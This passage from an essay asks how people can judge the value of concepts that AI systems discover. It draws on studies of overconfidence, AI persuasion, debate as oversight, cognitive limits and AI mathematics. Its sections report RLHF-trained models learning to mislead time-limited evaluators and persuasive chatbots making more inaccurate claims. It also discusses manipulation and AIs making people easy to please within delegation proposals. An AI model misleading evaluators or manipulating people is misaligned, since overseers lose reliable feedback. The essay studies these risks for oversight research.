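Experiments with language models have had similar results. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers and colleagues (2025) asked people to estimate how likely a model's answers were to be right. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers, even when the answers were no more accurate. In *AI Makes You Smarter but None the Wiser*, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) had people use ChatGPT to solve 20 logic problems from a law school admission test. Participants scored about 3 points higher than people usually do alone, but overestimated their scores by about 4 points.

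### Opinions that move without understanding

An AI can learn to exploit this overconfidence even if nobody intends it to. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen and colleagues trained models on human approval, the standard method at the time, and gave evaluators a few minutes to check each answer. After training, the models were better at convincing the evaluators but no better at the tasks. The rate at which evaluators accepted wrong answers rose by 24 percentage points for questions about a long text and by 18 points for programming problems. Those models are now old, but rewarding approval still creates an incentive to mislead evaluators, unless developers can correct for the evaluators' mistaken beliefs.

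*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) measured how far chatbots can deliberately shift opinions, by having 19 models argue with nearly 77,000 people in Britain about 707 political issues. Tailoring the arguments to each person made them only slightly more persuasive. The most successful of eight strategies was to supply a lot of facts and evidence, which was 27% more persuasive than simply telling the model to be persuasive. But when the researchers told one version of GPT-4o to use this strategy, the share of its claims that fact-checking rated as accurate fell from 78% to 62%.

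The errors were probably a side effect of the strategy rather than the reason it worked. When the researchers told another model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that chatbots persuaded voters mainly with relevant facts and evidence, some of it inaccurate. In all three countries studied, models that argued for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims.

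By 2026, AI was more persuasive than elite human debaters in text conversations. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) measured people's agreement with a policy on a scale from 0 to 100. Compared with a chat about something unrelated, a conversation with an AI shifted agreement by about 14 points, and one with an elite debater by about 8. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and message length, it was only as persuasive as debaters who had practised against it. The limit also cut the number of checkable claims the AI made from about 37 per conversation to about 12.

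People could barely tell when the claims were false. The share of inaccurate claims in a conversation had almost no correlation (0.05) with people's sense that the other party had lied or made things up. Their sense of having learned a lot was as strongly associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones. The AI's advantage over human persuaders was also larger among people who knew less about the issue, and nobody starts with any knowledge of a newly discovered concept.

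An explanation can persuade people by informing them. Someone who changes her mind because of a true and relevant fact has judged well, and in the 2025 British study, fact-checking rated 81% of all the claims as accurate. But we can't tell from the size of a shift in opinion how much of it came from such facts. And a patient who heard 30 true claims in favour of lowering the quantity, and none of the equally true claims against it, would learn a lot but could still reach the wrong conclusion.

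Researchers had told these chatbots to persuade people, which a hospital wouldn't do, but Wen's models misled evaluators without being told to. Telling people that they are reading an AI's words isn't enough to protect them either. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, most participants who saw such a label believed it, but the messages persuaded them about as much as unlabelled ones did.

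More reassuringly, the AI's effect in the 2026 study had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 when people were contacted again five to ten months later. But developers usually collect value feedback right after people have read something, when the effect is largest. A model trained on those answers would learn from opinions that many of the people later stopped holding.

### Letting two AIs argue

If one AI can mislead people by leaving things out, a second AI could point out what is missing. In AI debate, two models argue for opposite answers and a person decides between them. The usual comparison is consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), judges are less accurate under consultancy than under debate when the adviser argues for the wrong answer half the time. In consultancies with human advisers, many of the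 judges' mistakes happened because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested debate with 507 human judges across several experiments. The topics were little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Judges chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate, but did not really change after a session with a single adviser (51.3% to 48.8%).

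Debate clearly helped, but guessing would give 50%. The percentages imply that 92 people judged the main debates, too few for a score of 57.6% to be clearly better than guessing. The starting point was low partly because the researchers chose judges so that about half began with a false belief about the topic.

Carro and colleagues also asked some judges about a related statement that the debate hadn't covered. Accuracy was 50.6% before the debate and 58.4% after. The researchers take this as a sign that the benefit carries over, but the increase was not statistically significant. This test matters more for value feedback than the one on the debated statement, because an AI has to extend the feedback to new cases.

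Two other results are more encouraging. The accuracy of a vote that gave confident judges more weight rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Judges who were at least 75% confident after a debate were right 74% of the time, compared with 61% for all judges. So after people have heard both sides, their confidence is some evidence that they are right, despite the illusions of understanding.

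*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports an earlier experiment that supports the same conclusion. Debate improved accuracy by 6.9%, while a single adviser reduced it by 1.3%. But debate may help less as AI improves. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports that debate did best of four oversight games, but that all four worked less well as the supervised system became stronger.

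The questions in all these experiments had right answers, so researchers could count mistakes. If two AIs debated whether the hospital quantity causes strokes, a trial could eventually show which was right. But if they debated whether the quantity is bad for its own sake, nobody would have an answer to check the patient's verdict against. The debate could still help her, because one AI could point out how the quantity resembles pain and the other how it differs, but the better debater might persuade her regardless of what the quantity is like.

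### Checking a judgment

Researchers can test what a judgment depends on even if they don't know the right answer. Suppose a hospital uses an AI to teach 400 people about the quantity. The hospital then asks them whether doctors should lower the quantity in patients whose recovery it doesn't affect, so people can't simply base their answers on its effect on recovery. Of these people, 70% say yes.

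**Predicting unseen cases.** The hospital shows everyone 20 new patients' records, chosen so that age doesn't help predict the answer, and asks them whether the quantity is high or low in each patient. Half of the 400 people get at least 15 right, which only about 2% would do by guessing. Of these 200, 60% want doctors to lower the quantity, compared with 80% of the rest. The original 70% therefore counted both groups equally, even though one of them couldn't recognise the quantity.

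**Repeating the question in other words.** Before teaching them, the hospital had randomly assigned people to one of two wordings. One asked whether doctors should lower the quantity, and the other whether they should leave it alone. Among the 200 who passed the sorting test, 66% favoured lowering it under the first wording and 54% under the second. If the groups are comparable, a gap of 12 points means that at least 12% of people would have answered differently if they had received the other wording. The true share could be much larger, because people who would have switched in opposite directions cancel out. (With 100 people per wording, a gap of this size could also be chance.)

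**Changing the explainer.** The hospital can't make people forget a lesson, so it recruits new people. One AI teaches half of them and makes the best case for lowering the quantity. Another AI teaches the other half from the same records and makes the best case against lowering it. About equal numbers in each half pass the sorting test, and the hospital follows 100 of those who pass from each half. After a single lesson, 85% of the first group and 35% of the second want doctors to lower the quantity. By the same reasoning as before, at least half of these people would have answered differently after the other lesson.

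A gap like this doesn't prove that anyone was steered, because each lesson may have included true, relevant facts that were missing from the other. So the hospital also gives each group the other lesson. Then the groups differ only in which lesson they heard first.

Six months later, when much of the persuasive effect should have worn off, the hospital asks everyone again. The table shows the share of each group that wants doctors to lower the quantity.

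| First lesson | After one lesson | After both lessons | Six months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case for lowering it | 85% | 70% | 63% |
| Case against lowering it | 35% | 50% | 57% |
| Gap | 50 points | 20 points | 6 points |

The gap falls from 50 points to 20 once both groups have heard both cases, so much of the original difference probably came from arguments and facts that each group had not yet heard. The remaining 20 points come from the order of the lessons, which has nothing to do with the quantity. After six months the gap is small enough to be due to chance, and about 60% of people favour lowering the quantity. That figure is much better for the hospital to use than the 85% or 35% it would have recorded after a single lesson.

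The hospital should also repeat the sorting test after six months. If people can no longer recognise the quantity, their answers may agree only because they have forgotten what they were judging. If the hospital asked again after only four weeks, it could mistake the lingering effect of a persuasive lesson for a settled view. In the 2025 British study, between 36% and 42% of a chatbot's effect on opinions remained after a month.

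Someone could pass all four checks without basing her judgment on the quantity. Suppose she thinks doctors should never interfere with anything they don't fully understand. She might sort the records perfectly and oppose lowering the quantity regardless of the wording, the teacher or the month. The hospital could find this out by teaching her a second unfamiliar quantity, one that resembles pain much less, and asking the same question about it. If she gave the same answer for the same reason, the hospital would learn only her view of interference.

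## Is there a distance beyond which people cannot give a usable judgment?

Half of the people in the imaginary hospital still couldn't recognise the quantity after their lesson. They may have needed a longer lesson, or the quantity may have been so far from anything they knew that no lesson would have worked. Developers need to know which, because more teaching can help only in the first case.

### Measuring conceptual distance

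Conceptual distance is the amount a person has to learn, so the most direct measure is the number of examples or hours she needs before she can sort new cases reliably. Researchers can find this number only by teaching her, but they can estimate it in advance by comparing how she and the AI judge similarity. They show both the same three items and ask whether the first is more like the second or the third. The more often the two disagree, the greater the estimated distance.

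In *Alignment with Human Representations Supports Robust Few-Shot Learning* (2023), Sucholutsky and Griffiths compared human similarity judgments with those of 491 image models. The models that agreed most with people were good at learning new categories from a few examples, but so were the models that agreed least, and those in between did worst. So we can't infer from an AI's success that its concepts are close to human ones.

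Sucholutsky, Collins and colleagues (2024) then studied teaching in *Representational Alignment Supports Effective Teaching*. A teaching program chose a few labelled examples, and learners, some of them programs and some people, had to label the remaining items. Learners did worse the more their judgments of how similar the items were differed from the teacher's. A somewhat inaccurate teacher could be more useful than an accurate one whose similarity judgments were very different from the learner's.

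For example, suppose an AI arranges eight patients in a row, from A to H, by their level of the hospital quantity. The level is low in A to D and high in E to H. The AI tells a doctor that B is low and G is high, and she gives every other patient the label of whichever example she thinks is nearer. The table shows what happens if she arranges the patients differently from the AI.

| The doctor's arrangement | New patients she labels correctly |
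|---|---|
| A B C D E F G H | 6 of 6 |
| A B C **E D** F G H | 4 of 6 |
| A B **F E D C** G H | 2 of 6 |

In the last row, she would do better by guessing. If she then said that the quantity was harmless, she would mostly be talking about the wrong patients. But the AI can still teach her by labelling B, F, C and G, after which she gets the other four right. She needs twice as many examples because her arrangement is unusual, and the AI has to know about the arrangement to choose them well.

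### How much a person can hold in mind

Some concepts may be hard for everyone, however well the teacher knows the learner. Halford, Baker and colleagues (2005) tested this in *How Many Variables Can Humans Process?* by asking 30 academics to interpret graphs of statistical interactions. For example, people might prefer fresh cakes to frozen ones, but more strongly for chocolate cakes than for carrot cakes, which is an interaction between two variables. If that difference also depends on whether the cakes have icing, the interaction has three variables. A correct interpretation of such a graph has to account for every variable.

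The academics were slower and less accurate with four variables than with three, and did no better than chance with five. Halford and colleagues concluded that people can process about four interacting variables at once.

Suppose the hospital quantity is harmful or harmless depending on a patient's age, sex, kidney function, diet and other medication, and each factor changes the effect of all the others. If each factor has two possible values, there are 32 kinds of patient. A doctor could look up the right answer in a list of 32 entries, but she probably couldn't see the pattern in it.

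Feldman (2000), in *Minimization of Boolean Complexity in Human Concept Learning*, studied how people learn categories that depend on several yes-or-no features. He tested 41 logically different types of category and found that their difficulty was roughly proportional to the length of the shortest formula that defines them. The length is the number of times the formula mentions a feature:

- "Old" has length 1.
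- "Old and a smoker, or young and a non-smoker" has length 4.
- "An odd number of the features old, smoker and diabetic" has length 10, because the formula has to cover several combinations.

The exact formula lengths are open to dispute. Vigo (2006), in *A Note on the Complexity of Boolean Concepts*, found shorter formulas for some of these categories, and the new lengths no longer matched the order of difficulty in a classic experiment. Still, both Feldman and Halford found that complexity makes learning harder. Difficulty rose steadily with length in Feldman's experiments, while Halford's academics failed almost completely once there was a fifth variable.

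### Notation, tools and other people

Both experiments tested people on unfamiliar material and gave them little time to form new concepts. Outside the laboratory, people get around their limits by inventing intermediate concepts. Suppose the doctor first learns the word "matched" for patients who are either diabetic smokers or neither diabetic nor smokers. Its formula has length 4. She can then define the third category on Feldman's scale as "old and matched, or young and unmatched", which also has length 4, instead of learning a single formula of length 10.

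Halford's own theory allows for this. People who understand speed can treat it as one variable, although it depends on distance and time. While they do so, they can't attend to distance and time separately. Similarly, a doctor who thinks of her patients as matched or unmatched may overlook that "matched" includes both the sickest and the healthiest patients, which could matter a great deal to her verdict.

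In *On the Dynamics of Observation and Semantics*, Li (2026) argues more generally that any physical mind has an upper limit on the complexity of a single mental step, but can reach distant ideas through a chain of steps, each below that limit. The limit comes from the minimum heat that a computer or brain must give off when it erases information. This doesn't help locate the human limit, though. By Li's formula, a brain running on about 20 watts could process roughly 7 × 10²¹ bits a second, yet Halford's academics had trouble with 32 combinations, so something other than heat must have limited them.

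Tools help in a similar way to notation. Few people can multiply 4,738 by 296 in their heads, but most can do it on paper. A computer could let the doctor vary one of the five factors at a time and watch the harm change. This would improve her judgment only if she came to see what the harmful cases had in common. If the computer just flagged which patients to worry about, she would only be relying on an instrument.

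People can also divide the work. About a hundred mathematicians contributed to the classification of finite simple groups, a proof that fills more than 10,000 journal pages, and probably few of them understood all of it in detail. A hospital could ask one specialist about the quantity's effects on the heart and another about its effects on sleep. De Font-Reaulx's formula adds up the impacts, so a team can work out the total without any member understanding all of them.

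Final value may not split up so easily. Moore argued in *Principia Ethica* that the value of a whole can differ from the sum of the values of its parts. For instance, someone who heard each instrument's part of a symphony separately would struggle to judge how good the symphony was. If five specialists each understood one-fifth of the hospital quantity, none of their opinions would be about the whole quantity, so at least one person would have to understand enough of the whole to judge it.

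### Are some things closed to human minds?

Notation, tools and teamwork let people understand more, but some concepts may still be out of reach. In *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?*, the philosopher Colin McGinn (1989) calls a property "cognitively closed" to a kind of mind if that mind cannot form a concept of it. A monkey, for example, will never grasp the concept of an electron, though electrons are real. McGinn sees no reason why human minds should be free of such limits.

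McGinn's main candidate is whatever property of the brain produces consciousness. People know their experiences through introspection and their brains through observation, and neither method shows them both. If they try to infer the property that connects the two from what they observe in brains, he thinks they will only arrive at more physical properties.

Even if McGinn is right, this ignorance doesn't prevent most value judgments. Everyone knows that toothache is bad without knowing how neurons produce it. But the same ignorance would seriously hinder people in judging the moral status of a very unfamiliar being, because they would want to know whether it had the same property.

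McGinn also thinks that nobody can fully grasp an experience of a kind they can't have. No human knows what it is like for a bat to find its way by echoes, for example. This is a better candidate for an absolute limit on value judgments, since more study wouldn't help. But people might still recognise that a bat was in distress, and that could be enough to decide how to treat it.

The physicist David Deutsch defends the opposite view in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). He argues that people can understand anything that has an explanation. All general-purpose computers can run the same programs, given enough time and memory, and Deutsch regards thinking as a kind of computation. He concludes that a cleverer being would differ from people only in speed and memory, both of which people can increase with tools.

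In a talk reported by Physics World, the physicist Schwartz suggested that people may be unable to understand a theory of everything, just as cats will never understand chess. Deutsch could reply that cats can't write, use algebra or explain things to one another, so people aren't in the same position. That seems fair, but it doesn't show that these abilities are enough to understand every subject.

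Deutsch's argument also has a gap. With enough time and paper, a person could carry out every calculation an AI makes and arrive at its answer without understanding anything about the program. Deutsch thinks people also have the creativity to find explanations, but the fact that all computers can run the same programs doesn't prove this.

His argument also puts no limit on how long an explanation can be. Someone who read 250 words a minute, eight hours a day, for 50 years would read about 2.2 billion words, so she could never finish an explanation of three billion words, even if every sentence was clear. Ten thousand words may be too many for a patient who has to decide this week.

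### Patterns with no short description

Some patterns may need explanations of that length. In Noahpinion's *A conversation with Claude*, the economist Noah Smith points out that human science depends on compressing many observations into a short law that people can remember and pass on. But nature may also contain stable, useful patterns too complex for anyone to hold in mind. Smith thinks AI could find and use these patterns but probably couldn't communicate them to people.

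Most possible categories cannot be compressed. Twenty yes-or-no features distinguish about a million kinds of patient (2²⁰ = 1,048,576). A category is a choice of which kinds to include, so there are 2 to the power of 1,048,576 possible categories. There are far fewer short descriptions than categories, so nearly all categories have no definition much shorter than a list of whether each of the million kinds is included.

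An AI couldn't learn such a category either, unless it saw nearly every kind of patient. If it predicts new cases successfully, it must have found some regularity. The worrying patterns are regular enough for an AI to store in a few gigabytes but far too long for a person to read.

Smith's example of such a pattern is human language, which computers learned to use although nobody had written down simple laws for it. Children learn to speak without reading a grammar book, and adults can tell a polite request from a rude one without being able to state the rule. So people can still reach the third grade of understanding, sorting new cases, when a pattern has no short description, if their brains happen to be good at it. But language is an unusually favourable case because people made it for one another, and nothing similar ensures that they will be good at recognising a pattern in blood chemistry.

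### When a translation must exist

A concept can also be close to people without their realising it. Wentworth and Lorell's theorem on natural latents gives conditions under which this is certain. Let Λ be the AI's concept, Λ′ the doctor's own concepts, and *X*₁ and *X*₂ the patients' blood tests and sleep records. If Λ can be worked out from *X*₁ alone and also from *X*₂ alone, and Λ′ accounts for everything *X*₁ and *X*₂ have in common, then the AI's concept can be worked out from concepts the doctor already has.

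Wentworth and Lorell show that the result still holds approximately when the conditions nearly hold. A simple version uses a standard inequality from information theory:

*H*(Λ | Λ′) ≤ *I*(*X*₁; *X*₂ | Λ′) + *H*(Λ | *X*₁) + *H*(Λ | *X*₂)

*H*(Λ | Λ′) is the uncertainty, in bits, that remains about the AI's concept, Λ, for someone who knows the doctor's, Λ′. *I* is how much information the blood tests and sleep records still give about each other once the doctor's concepts are taken into account. The last two terms are the uncertainty about Λ for someone who sees only the blood tests and for someone who sees only the sleep records.

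Suppose Λ is either high or low, and the three terms on the right are 0.1, 0.05 and 0.05. Then at most 0.2 bits of uncertainty about Λ remain, so a doctor who made perfect use of her own concepts would sort at least 90% of patients correctly. If all three terms doubled, the guarantee would fall to 80%, so the translation gets worse gradually as the conditions fail.

Researchers could check one of the theorem's conditions for a real model by testing whether they can recover the model's concept from separate parts of the data. If the concept showed up only in one unusual scan, the theorem would not apply, although people might still learn the concept. The theorem also assumes that the doctor predicts as well as the AI. And the function that turns her concepts into the AI's could be so complicated that she would never find it.

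### What mathematicians managed in 2026

Mathematics provides the best recent evidence on how far people can follow AI, because in 2026 AI systems produced many results that experts then tried to understand. One was a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which is about maps that use polynomial formulas to send each point in space to a point. The conjecture is that if the Jacobian determinant, a quantity computed from the formulas, is the same non-zero number everywhere, then no two points are sent to the same place.

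The counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture sends three different points to the same place, and anyone who knows calculus can check it in a few minutes. But Terence Tao writes in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (What's new, 2026) that it looked like a "massive miracle", because over a thousand unwanted terms had to cancel, far more than the number of coefficients anyone could adjust.

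Tao explains most of the miracle by multiplying simple polynomials. A linear polynomial has one root and a quadratic has two, so their product is a cubic with three. Any of the cubic's roots could have come from the linear factor, so there are usually three different pairs of factors with the same product. But changing a pair very slightly moves the roots only slightly, so it stays clear which root belongs to which factor. The map therefore never merges points that are close together but does merge some that are far apart, as a counterexample requires.

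In one step, the set of pairs must have the same shape as ordinary three-dimensional space, which works only if Tao slices it in a particular way. He can verify this by calculation but has no fully satisfying geometric explanation. In *Jacobian Conjecture*, Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen took a different approach and explained why the formulas contain the terms they do, but not the numbers in front of them. So people understood the counterexample only partly, and what they couldn't explain depended on the approach they took.

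People made faster progress with the 3SUM hypothesis. The hypothesis was that no program can search a list of *n* numbers for three that add up to zero in substantially fewer than *n*² steps. Claude found an algorithm that refuted it. Alman and Vassilevska Williams then worked to understand, simplify and strengthen the algorithm, as they describe in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (2026). Their version needs about *n*¹·⁹⁹⁹² steps. It adapts a method for multiplying tables of numbers that Don Coppersmith published in 1982, leaving out the steps that contribute only to unwanted entries. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried similar ideas with other algebraic identities before, without success, so the discovery was close to what two leading experts already knew.

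The Exponential Time Hypothesis, a claim about how long it takes to solve certain logic puzzles, was refuted on 26 October. According to Geekweek's *Sztuczna inteligencja obaliła słynną hipotezę. Matematycy łapią się za głowy*, three scientists had spent ten days making OpenAI's proof readable, but nobody had fully analysed all the material when the company announced the result. Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) reports that other researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Hundreds of earlier results had relied on the hypothesis, and by November Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) had shown in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* how to rebuild many of them on a weaker hypothesis that is still plausible.

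Researchers also judged the refutation's instrumental value in the same month as the announcement, by working out how much it mattered in practice. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) estimates that algorithms of one such type gain nothing on general puzzles with fewer than about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ variables. The observable universe contains only about 2²⁶⁶ atoms.

Russell Impagliazzo, who helped propose the hypothesis, was less cheerful than some of his colleagues. In The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026), he says that a person who solves a problem also shares the thought process behind it, "which is often more valuable than the solution itself". He expects that, at least until next year, AI will do much of the solving and people will verify and explain.

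These cases are encouraging, but the concepts involved were probably close to ones people already had. The AI systems had learned from human mathematics and stated their results in its language. When an OpenAI model disproved a famous conjecture about distances between points, Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Scientific American, in *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet*, that the model had not invented anything fundamentally new. Famous problems also attract the people best able to explain the answers. A quantity in a hospital's prediction model is not stated in terms people already use, and it does not attract such experts.

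### Physics that physicists can't follow

Mario Krenn of the University of Tübingen expects the distances to grow. 72news.ru summarises his views from an excerpt from Grace Huckins's book *The Prediction Revolution* in MIT Technology Review. Krenn thinks computers will probably soon produce solutions in physics that physicists can no longer understand. He finds this unacceptable because he believes the purpose of physics is to understand things from first principles.

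Krenn doesn't think the problem is hopeless, though. He wants tools that break an incomprehensible solution into manageable pieces, and thinks neural networks might be able to do this. His proposal resembles the doctor's two short lessons about matched patients. It would work for any solution that has suitable pieces, but an incompressible pattern might not have any.

In the same excerpt, Been Kim, one of the researchers who taught AlphaZero's ideas to chess grandmasters, accepts that science has no obvious equivalent of chess puzzles, and that scientists would probably not be satisfied with solving problems by a method they couldn't explain to colleagues. She sees no guarantee that scientists will be able to learn from complex scientific models.

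In *AI's black box problem*, the physicist David Sutherland of the University of Glasgow tells Malone that reproducing a model's results matters more to him than interpreting the model. Reproducibility is a reasonable standard for deciding whether a prediction is true, but not for judging final value.

### Too much to read

People may run out of time to judge AI's discoveries before they lose the ability to understand them. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) argues that the volume of AI output will overwhelm human oversight long before experts become unable to understand individual pieces of it. In mathematics, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on one day in October 2026, according to Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial*. A mathematician who read one a day would need nearly two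 years to read them all. Asimov Press likewise warns that useful discoveries could be buried in more output than any institution can process.

Bodkin and colleagues support their argument with data on public AI software projects at 224 organisations. Between early 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, regular contributors increased the amount of code they submitted by a median of 183%. By June 2026, human reviewers' comments per line had fallen to 36% of their early-2024 level for code with signs of AI use, and to 46% for other code.

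These figures suggest that reviewers are spreading a similar amount of attention over nearly three times as much code, rather than simply becoming lazy. If they make 36–46% as many comments per line on 2.8 times as much code, the total number of comments is about the same or slightly higher. This calculation is rough because the figures cover slightly different groups. Comments are also an imperfect measure of understanding, since clear code needs fewer of them.

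Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits. An independent auditor picks a piece of work and calls in the people responsible for it at short notice. In a meeting of perhaps 90 minutes, they have to explain how it is designed, how it behaves and what they concluded from it, without using AI to produce their answers. Nobody has to know everything, but at least one person has to understand each important part. If they fail, the company must pause any release that depends on the work until they have fixed the problem.

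Auditors don't need to check every project. If a fraction *f* of all projects would fail, the chance that *n* random audits find at least one failure is 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ. A 99% chance of finding one takes 17 audits if a quarter of projects would fail, and 90 if 5% would. No company has tried the audits yet, and although they can reveal a lack of understanding, they don't give people more time to understand.

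They would also need changes before they could help with value feedback. AI-discovered concepts are inside the trained model, but Bodkin and colleagues don't expect anyone to explain what happens there, because the field doesn't understand it well enough. A hospital could adapt the audit by choosing some of the quantities its patients had approved of and testing whether the patients could still recognise them in new cases.

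Simon and Zou's autoencoders produced 61,440 features, even though the protein model they studied was small. A person who spent an hour learning and judging each feature would need about 35 working years. A hospital that wanted 20 opinions on each would have to pay for about 700 years of work. Many features would turn out to be duplicates or familiar ideas, but someone would have to check them to find out which.

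### A limit or a rising cost?

Most of this evidence suggests that the effort required rises with distance. The doctor with the unusual arrangement needed twice as many examples, Feldman's categories became steadily harder as their formulas grew, and Tao explained all but one step of the counterexample. Halford's result is the main evidence of sudden failure, but it applies to people who have to keep five unfamiliar variables in mind at once. Unfamiliar kinds of experience are a more convincing exception, because teaching can't replace having them.

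None of these studies measured value judgments, so nobody knows whether their quality declines at the same rate as understanding. Researchers could find out by teaching people a series of increasingly unfamiliar concepts and measuring, after each hour of teaching, how well they sort new cases and how much their verdicts depend on the wording of the question. If the sorting scores kept rising, more teaching would be worthwhile. If they stayed flat, the concept might be too unfamiliar for people to learn, or the lessons might be bad, and researchers would have to try several teachers to tell which.

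The distance also depends on which judgment people have to make. The effects of the hospital quantity may be easy to learn, even if recognising the quantity takes months. So as concepts become stranger, people will probably lose the ability to judge their final value long before their instrumental value.

Even if the time needed to learn a quantity rises gradually, there is still a cut-off in practice, because people have limited time. Suppose a hospital can pay its patients for 1,000 hours of study a year, and a typical new quantity takes one person 20 hours to learn. If the AI finds ten quantities, the hospital can teach each of them to five people. If it finds 1,000, the hospital can teach at most 50 of them, each to one person, and must ignore the rest.

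## What can be done when people cannot judge a concept directly?

A hospital that can teach only 50 of its AI's 1,000 quantities can still judge the other 950 by their effects, provided that the effects are familiar and the AI reports them honestly. Judging final value and moral status requires another method, and researchers who study how to supervise AI that knows more than people do have suggested several substitutes for direct judgment. People could leave the decision to wiser people in the future, avoid situations where their concepts stop working, correct the feedback they have already given, or train an AI to extend their values.

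### Leaving it to a later self

Christiano and colleagues also asked what a powerful AI should aim at if narrow elicitation, meaning clear answers in familiar terms, was all it could offer. "How good are the consequences of this action?" is outside its scope, so they suggest that people judge only the near future, and choose who should judge the rest:

1. A person thinks only about the next 24 hours. The AI is comparing many possible actions, and each would lead to a slightly different version of her tomorrow. She asks factual questions about these versions, such as whether they are safe.
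2. She picks the version whose decisions she would trust most. If the AI locks the door tonight, tomorrow's version of her gets fed, and if it doesn't, she misses a meal. She will probably pick the one who ate. She may also pick somebody else, for example if she is about to die or thinks another person would decide more wisely.
3. That delegate picks another delegate in the same way, and so on. None of these people exist yet, so the AI has to predict whom each of them would choose.
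4. After many rounds, the delegates have learned enough to have opinions about the far future. The AI takes the action that it predicts the final delegate would like best.

Although the patient can't tell whether the hospital quantity is a kind of suffering, she can say that she would trust her judgment more after a year of studying it than after a year under sedation. Step 2 requires no judgment harder than this one.

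The difficulty now arises at step 4, because an AI with no data on how people would judge the quantity also has no data on how the final delegate would judge it. Christiano and colleagues don't expect the AI to predict such opinions in any detail. They think it only has to keep people safe, gain resources and influence on their behalf, and hand these over when people work out what they want. The AI can predict that future people would hate being powerless even if it knows nothing else about their views.

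So in practice the chain of delegates would give the AI a reason to keep the choice open, but would not settle whether to raise the quantity. Keeping the choice open is good advice about a drug that leaves the body in a day, but doesn't help a patient who will die within a month unless she takes it.

The proposal also rests on some large assumptions. Keeping people safe and fairly happy has to be easy enough that it doesn't interfere with an AI's complicated plans to gain influence. People have to be content with AI systems that look after the basics, by present moral standards, and otherwise wait. The people and the AI must also reason about their situation at least as well as Christiano and colleagues do. The first assumption seems the weakest. If keeping people safe were hard, cautious people would lose influence to reckless ones, so their wise final delegate would have little left to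 decide.

### Small errors and clever advertisements

Each delegate chooses the next, so mistakes could accumulate. If each daily choice had a 0.1% chance of being a mistake that no later delegate would undo, the chance of going ten years without such a mistake would be 0.999³⁶⁵⁰, or about 3%.

Christiano and colleagues reply that people already run this risk. Everyone makes choices today that affect who they will be tomorrow, and people can only develop good judgment through a long series of such days. They argue that people with an AI can be just as careful as people without one. They admit that it isn't clear whether this process leads to a good outcome, but think the question is much the same with or without AI.

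This is a fair reply for people who live through the ten years. They have friends who argue with them, and they see how their decisions turn out. An AI that works through the whole chain in advance has only its own predictions of those friends and results. If it is wrong about the tenth delegate, it will probably be wrong about all the later ones, and nobody will be there to object. The AI would have to keep replacing its predictions with real people's opinions as those came in.

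Manipulation is harder to deal with, because a person who checks on tomorrow's version of herself can see whether she has eaten but not whether someone has manipulated her. In Christiano and colleagues' example, a brilliant marketer who wants the world to contain more paperclips shows someone a ten-second advertisement. Five years later, she decides that paperclips are wonderful and devotes her time to making them. Every day in between looked normal, and the last future self in the chain, who judges the result, approves of it.

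Christiano and colleagues answer that this kind of manipulation is rare unless somebody selects it with great care. Before she sees the advertisement, she doesn't mind which of a thousand possible ones it will be. The AI can consider a version of her for each advertisement she might have seen. If 999 versions dislike the idea of a world full of paperclips and one loves it, the AI should follow the 999. Nobody has to understand how the advertisement worked, or even notice that it was manipulative. But the AI has to work out what would have happened if its rivals had acted differently, and they think this could remain unsolved even after researchers learn how to get honest answers.

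It might also be easier for the AI to make future people easy to please than to serve them well. The proposed remedy is to have people in one possible future judge a different one, so that making the inhabitants of a future easy to please would not raise that future's score.

Taking the majority view of many versions of people goes wrong when the unusual version is right. For example, people might slowly lose their minds breathing almost any mixture of gases other than the air they evolved in. Most versions would then be mad, and an AI that followed the majority would mistake their views for wise ones. Christiano and colleagues therefore add a presumption in favour of the conditions that people are adapted to.

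Both rules work badly for new concepts. Suppose that only one of a thousand possible courses of study would let the patient grasp the hospital quantity, and that she would then recognise it as a form of suffering. The 999 versions of her who took other courses would see nothing wrong with it, so the AI would discount the only one who understood. People are also not adapted to studying alien concepts. The AI consults the majority only among futures that she likes equally well, so she could avoid the first problem by stating in advance that she prefers a version of herself who can recognise the quantity in new cases. But somebody would first have to tell her that there was something to recognise.

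### Staying where concepts are clear

Christiano and colleagues argue that a good future raises no borderline questions about whether people are alive and well, and that if the answer becomes ambiguous, something has already gone wrong. This also suggests that an AI could reject a plan because the answer would be unclear, without working out what the answer is.

When a result is ambiguous in itself, people can ask about its history. If an AI builds a strawberry from scratch, it is debatable whether the result counts as a strawberry. People can avoid that doubt by asking for one that somebody picked from a plant descended, seed by seed, from a plant that was alive before the AI did anything unusual. Similarly, a patient could ask to get better through sleep, food and healing, and refuse a plan that would replace her with a healthy person who might not be her.

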